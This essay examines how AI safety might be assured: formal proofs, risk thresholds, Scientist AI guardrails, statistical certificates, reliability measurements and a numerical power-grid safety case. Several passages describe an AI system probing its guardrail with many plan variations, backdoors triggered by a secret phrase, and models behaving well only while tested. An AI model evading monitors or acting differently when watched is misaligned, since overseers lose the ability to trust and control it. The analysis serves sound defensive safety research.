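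Many of the most serious threats involve people, who are much harder to model than a spacecraft. Dickson argues that the only precise way to predict whether a new virus would harm someone is to simulate the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, but a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation would also need detailed data about the body's initial state. Researchers at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

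Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, answered in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can be imprecise as long as it errs on the side of caution. To show that a virus cannot infect people, scientists could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and reject the virus if any pair might let it into a cell. The check would wrongly reject some gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a human body. Astrée similarly includes states that the real program can never reach.

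The reply weakens Dickson's objection about precision, but the check covers only one route to harm. Dickson also mentions sequences that someone could insert directly into human cells, which would not need a protein to enter. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds considers the biology behind such proposals wildly beyond the state of the art. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that cautious models can be good enough to be useful.

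The comment praises the idea of monitoring the system during operation. Its claim that a real guarantee would make a monitor pointless is less convincing, because a proof about the grid depends on assumptions about demand, and a monitor can detect when demand leaves the assumed range. A simpler backup would then take over, as with run-time assurance in aircraft. Ammann describes a version in which the verifier only has to prove that the backup could still recover the system after the next two steps, rather than predict a whole year of operation.

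Dickson also says the approach's supporters believe they can guarantee failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied that a specification may itself contain a probability, for instance that the chance of an overload stays below one in 10,000 a year. This corrects Dickson's description of the proposal, but the verifier would then calculate with the probabilities in the world model, and those would need supporting data, like any other failure rate.

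Another objection is that buyers cannot easily tell whether a proof applies to the product they have. The buyer of a DNA synthesizer, for example, could check a proof that it cannot make smallpox, but would struggle to confirm that the machine's circuits match the ones in the proof. This would be even harder for someone using a chatbot on a distant server. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods for tying a proof to a particular system, but acknowledges that buyers would also need to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

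According to Ammann, the approach suits electricity grids, supply chains and critical software because engineers understand them well. It does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify what is safe. The approach may therefore be least useful for the general-purpose models that AI laws mainly address, although it could protect the infrastructure that such a model might attack.

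### What cheap proofs change

When Dickson and Ammann were writing, proofs about software still took a lot of expert labor. On Paris Métro line 14, engineers put about seven months of work into the proofs their tool could not complete. Tegmark and Omohundro call the effort behind the seL4 kernel "gargantuan." AI has since become much better at proving theorems. Ammann noted that success rates on one set of mathematical problems had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. By November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) could cite AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow, and a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in the proof checker Lean.

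Cheap proofs would remove one of the main reasons for avoiding formal methods and make it easier to change a system after approval. At Darlington, the regulator prohibited any change to the first shutdown software because each one might have required a new inspection. If AI can redo the proofs overnight, engineers can fix a bug or add a function without waiting long for complete evidence on the changed system.

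Advances in AI theorem proving help much less with writing the specification than with proving that a system meets it. Mathematicians had agreed on the exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before AI worked on it. A grid operator has no such statement of what "safe" means, and has to decide which failures matter, which data to trust and how much demand to allow for. If the operator enters the wrong rating for a power line, AI will prove that the grid meets the wrong requirement as easily as the right one.

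AI might even exploit a mistake in the model. Suppose one assumption is that a certain power line is always on and another implies that it is sometimes off. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including that no line will ever overload. The proof checker would accept the proof because each step is valid. The more proofs AI produces, the more important it becomes for people to examine the assumptions.

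Dickson predicted this division in 2024, saying that AI would help with proving but that there was little evidence it would help much with modeling and specification. Ammann is more hopeful, suggesting that AI assistants could propose specifications and search for surprising cases that satisfy them, such as a plan that protects every line by cutting off a hospital. People would still review the result, because full automation would expose them to the assistant's mistakes or deception. Hatfield-Dodds also favors using AI to write verified software, but does not consider this a substitute for research on the safety of AI itself. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that companies that gave up general-purpose AI for verified tools would be unable to compete.

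### Risk thresholds

Since nobody can specify everything a general-purpose model should avoid, some researchers would limit the probability of harm instead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three measures a regulator could use. Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor guide to danger. Capabilities are a better guide and still fairly easy to test. Estimates of the risk itself would be ideal, but they are very unreliable.

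They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to decide where the capability thresholds should be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator allows a model to add at most one in 10,000 to the yearly chance that criminals black out a national grid. If ten groups attempt this each year, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most:

10⁻⁴ / 10 = 10⁻⁵

Experts would then judge which capabilities could help a group by more than that, and the company would test for those capabilities. If a hundred groups were trying, the limit per group would be a tenth as high. Companies seldom know how many groups are trying. Koessler and colleagues point out that governments have intelligence about attackers, while companies have information about their models.

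A risk threshold has some advantages over a capability threshold that a company chooses by intuition. It applies the same scale to cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a company can see if it is being strict about one and lax about the other. A company that sets the number in advance also can't decide after testing that whatever risk it found is acceptable, though it can still lower its estimate of the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of an attack to a different group of assessors, who would be less able to steer the final result. This would not prevent ordinary errors from multiplying. If an attack has five steps and the assessors of each step guess half the true probability, the product is 1/32 of the true probability.

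Other industries do not offer an obvious number to copy. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits that Koessler and colleagues cite range from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ per year, a factor of 100,000. The baseline for measuring added risk is also open to dispute. If each company counts only the risk its model adds to that from competitors' models, each may find that it adds almost nothing, even though the models together add a lot.

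For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions about AI but not to determine them. The NRC has a similar rule for reactors, even though it has decades of failure data and well-established methods for using that data. Koessler and colleagues would rely more on risk thresholds if the estimates improved, and they want companies to start collecting data on near misses.

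### Scientist AI

A probability limit could also apply to each action an AI system takes while it runs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. It could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems, blocking any answer or action whose estimated probability of harm exceeded a set threshold.

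The system would have one part that generates explanations for what it observes and another that uses them to answer questions. Suppose the voltage on the grid has dipped. One explanation, with a probability of 90%, is a faulty meter, in which case a proposed command is harmless. The other is a damaged line, in which case the command has a one in a hundred chance of causing a blackout. The estimated probability of a blackout is:

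0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻³

A system that considered only the likelier explanation would have called the command safe. With a threshold of 10⁻⁴, the guardrail would block it.

A limit on the probability of harm from each action does not limit the total risk unless there is also a limit on the number of actions. If a system takes a million actions a year, and each has a one in a million chance of causing harm, it will cause about one harm a year. The probability estimates also have to be accurate. To confirm an estimate of one in a million with 99% confidence, testers would need to observe about 4.6 million actions that were given that estimate and find that none caused harm.

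The guarded system may also look for the guardrail's mistakes. If a guardrail misses one dangerous plan in a thousand, and the system submits a thousand independent variations, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards. In the short term, they would make one by retraining an existing frontier model. This is practical, but the guardrail might then share blind spots with the model it checks.

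Bengio and colleagues' long-term plan is to train the system from scratch so that each question has one correct probability according to its world model. If training reached its ideal end point, the system could not adjust its answers to influence people. Real training only comes close to this, but they expect more computing power to improve accuracy reliably, and would use estimates of the remaining error as a safety margin.

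### A statistical certificate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a regulator first set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which it applies. The developer would then test the finished neural network by sampling its behavior in those conditions, which would not require access to the network's weights. This separates the political question of how much risk to accept from the technical question of whether a system meets the limit.

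Levy and Perl use the example of a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. Testers start with a photograph in which the car's neural network correctly recognizes a pedestrian. They make many copies with random glare or noise and record the network's confidence in its strongest wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution, testers can calculate how often the score would be high enough to cause an error. They repeat this for many photographs, average the results and use Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for sampling error.

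The example sets the limit at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, but Levy and Perl report no measurements from a real braking system. Their method could hardly support such a figure. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, the inequality requires:

n = ln(200) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) = 2.65 × 10¹⁸ photographs

At a million photographs a second, this would take about 84,000 years. The bell curve is another weak point, because testers would have to assume that scores still follow it where they have no data. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a score about six standard deviations above the average, and a thousand samples would seldom include one more than four above it.

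Levy and Perl's method gives good estimates of larger probabilities. In one experiment on a language model with random typing errors, it estimated a robustness of 94.44%, and an exhaustive count gave 94.61%. An error of 0.17 percentage points is small for an estimate of that size, but it is 1.7 million times the limit of 10⁻⁹. The scores in such language experiments also often failed the test for a normal distribution, and the method gives no formal guarantee when that happens.

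Levy and Perl present aviation as evidence that their approach is possible. They say that flight controls must meet the limit of 10⁻⁹, that DO-178 derives its software requirements from such limits, and that this proves numerical safety thresholds can work for very complex systems. The standard does not support that conclusion for software. The committee behind DO-178B lacked confidence in the available estimates of software errors, and DO-178C does not let assessors use software levels as failure rates. Levy and Perl would require a numerical limit for software, which aviation does not.

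Levy and Perl's scheme would be more useful with a limit that testers can verify. A margin of one in a thousand would require 2.65 million photographs, which is feasible for a car maker. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the certificate would still not cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the agreed range. Random sampling could also miss a small region of inputs in which the network fails badly.

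### How reliable current models are

Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, measured how consistently leading models perform simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. They wrote 136 groups of four similar questions and had each model answer every question six times. From the results, they calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models got 96% to 98% of individual answers right, but averaged 86% on this stricter measure.

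These figures come from a test that is harder for models than ordinary simple questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. They are therefore not error rates for everyday use. People found the test easy but not trivial, and a single person got about 91% of the original questions right.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of single answers right. If its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right in only 70% of groups of 16. It did so in 92%, because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it almost always got wrong. Allowing it four attempts at a question instead of one raised its score by only 0.1 percentage points. Most of this model's errors behaved like systematic failures, so asking again would help as little as adding a second flight computer with the same program. Across all 18 models,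 about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

Using a different model to check an AI system may not help much either. In one group of questions about the positions of objects, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. The models answered it wrongly in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 of 324 attempts at the other three questions. An AI system and its checker might well both make this mistake, so engineers would have to measure how often the two fail together before multiplying their failure rates.

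Using more computing power for reasoning also helped Gemini 4 Carbon unevenly. Its score on the strict measure rose from 55% to 98% for mathematical tasks, but only from 67% to 70% for tasks that depended on vision. Developers of an AI guardrail therefore could not assume that more reasoning would correct every kind of mistake.

### Why a test result may not hold in use

A small change to a question can alter the result. In most groups where a leading model made errors, all its errors were on one of the four questions, so a tester who tried only the other three would have found none. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor formatting changes made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests in 5% to 20% of cases.

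Users also try harder than testers to find weaknesses. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. Someone could train a model to misbehave only when it sees a secret phrase, and testers who did not know the phrase might never see the model misbehave. A more capable model might recognize that it is being tested and behave well until it is in use.

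A system's surroundings change too, sometimes because of the system itself. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing its test driver, Dalrymple and colleagues infer that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The confidence level for that inference is 63%, and reaching 95% would take three million miles without an intervention. But once people get used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the test miles would no longer be representative of real traffic.

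### A safety case with numbers

The grid example can combine a proof with measured probabilities. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the AI system issues a million commands a year, and one in 10,000 would overload a line. A neural-network guardrail estimates the danger of each command and misses one hazardous command in a thousand. A simple program called an interlock then blocks any command that would push a line beyond its rating. Engineers have proved the interlock's code correct, but the interlock still fails one time in a thousand because of faulty sensors and other hardware.

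If the guardrail and the interlock fail independently, the expected number of harmful overloads is:

10⁶ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴ per year

Now suppose both of them take the line ratings from the same table, and the table gives one line its winter rating all year. Hot weather reduces the current that a line can safely carry, so in summer both safeguards would allow a command that overloads it. If this mistake accounts for 1% of the guardrail's misses, it adds:

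10⁶ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻³ per year

The total is about 1.1 × 10⁻³, eleven times the first result. The proof about the interlock is still correct, because the code enforces the rating it was given. Perfect sensors would reduce the total by only about a tenth. Retraining the guardrail to catch other kinds of hazardous commands would not reduce the contribution from the bad rating. To reduce that, the operator would have to correct the table or give the interlock separate measurements, such as the temperature of the line.

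Testers can confirm some of these figures much more easily than others. The counts below are for 99% confidence, by the same rule as for aircraft:

| Claim | Figure | Failure-free trials needed | Most suitable evidence from older regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous commands | 1 in 10,000 commands | None; engineers count the hazardous commands, about 100 a year | Records of starting events, as in nuclear risk assessment |
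| Guardrail misses | 1 in 1,000 hazardous commands | 4,600 hazardous commands | Statistical tests, as for British reactor software, and attacks by evaluators, as under the Common Criteria |
| Interlock failures | 1 in 1,000 demands | 4,600 demands | Proof of the code, as under DO-333 or the B method, and hardware failure rates, as under IEC 61508 |
| Shared failures | 1% of the guardrail's misses | 460 misses that the interlock stops | Common-cause analysis, as in aviation and IEC 61508 |
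| Both safeguards fail, if independent | 1 in a million hazardous commands | 4.6 million hazardous commands | Analysis of independence, since operation would take too long |
| Both fail, with the shared error | About 1 in 100,000 hazardous commands | About 460,000 hazardous commands | The same |

Collecting 4.6 million hazardous commands from the grid would take 46,000 years at a hundred a year. A simulator testing ten a second could finish in just over five days. But if the simulator used the same table of ratings, it would repeat the table's error and record the summer overload as safe, so the test would appear to confirm independence that doesn't exist.

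A safeguard also needs to be better than its target to be likely to pass. A guardrail that missed one hazardous command in a thousand would have only a 1% chance of getting through 4,600 trials without a miss. To have a 90% chance, it would have to miss no more than about one in 44,000.

None of the figures would be valid if an attacker knew about the wrong rating. The attacker could wait for a hot day and repeat the one command that both safeguards allow. The guardrail therefore needs to be tested as security products are, as well as statistically.

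### Confidence in the whole argument

The safety case could be wrong even if every figure in the table is right, because the analysts might have left something out. Levy and Perl say that regulators have to allow for the chance that a certified system's true failure rate is above the limit. In their scheme, the stated confidence accounts for bad luck in sampling but not for choosing the wrong conditions to sample.

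An assessor could include that doubt in the calculation. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure of the argument for the interlock, and thinks that if the argument is wrong, the interlock is useless. The guardrail alone would let through one harmful overload every ten years, so the expected number is:

0.99 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01 × 10⁻¹ = 1.1 × 10⁻³ per year

A 1% doubt about the argument therefore adds more to the estimated risk than all the failures the argument describes. To keep the doubt's contribution below 10⁻⁴, the assessor would have to be more than 99.9% sure that the argument is right. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, a track record could justify that confidence only if about a thousand similar arguments had all turned out to be right, and no one has such a record for advanced AI.

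The calculation can still show which part of a safety case needs more work. Here, an independent check of the line ratings would probably help more than another million simulated commands. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators require companies to explain their risk estimates in safety cases. They add that a regulator may have to produce its own estimates, because a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to be confident that it is safe.
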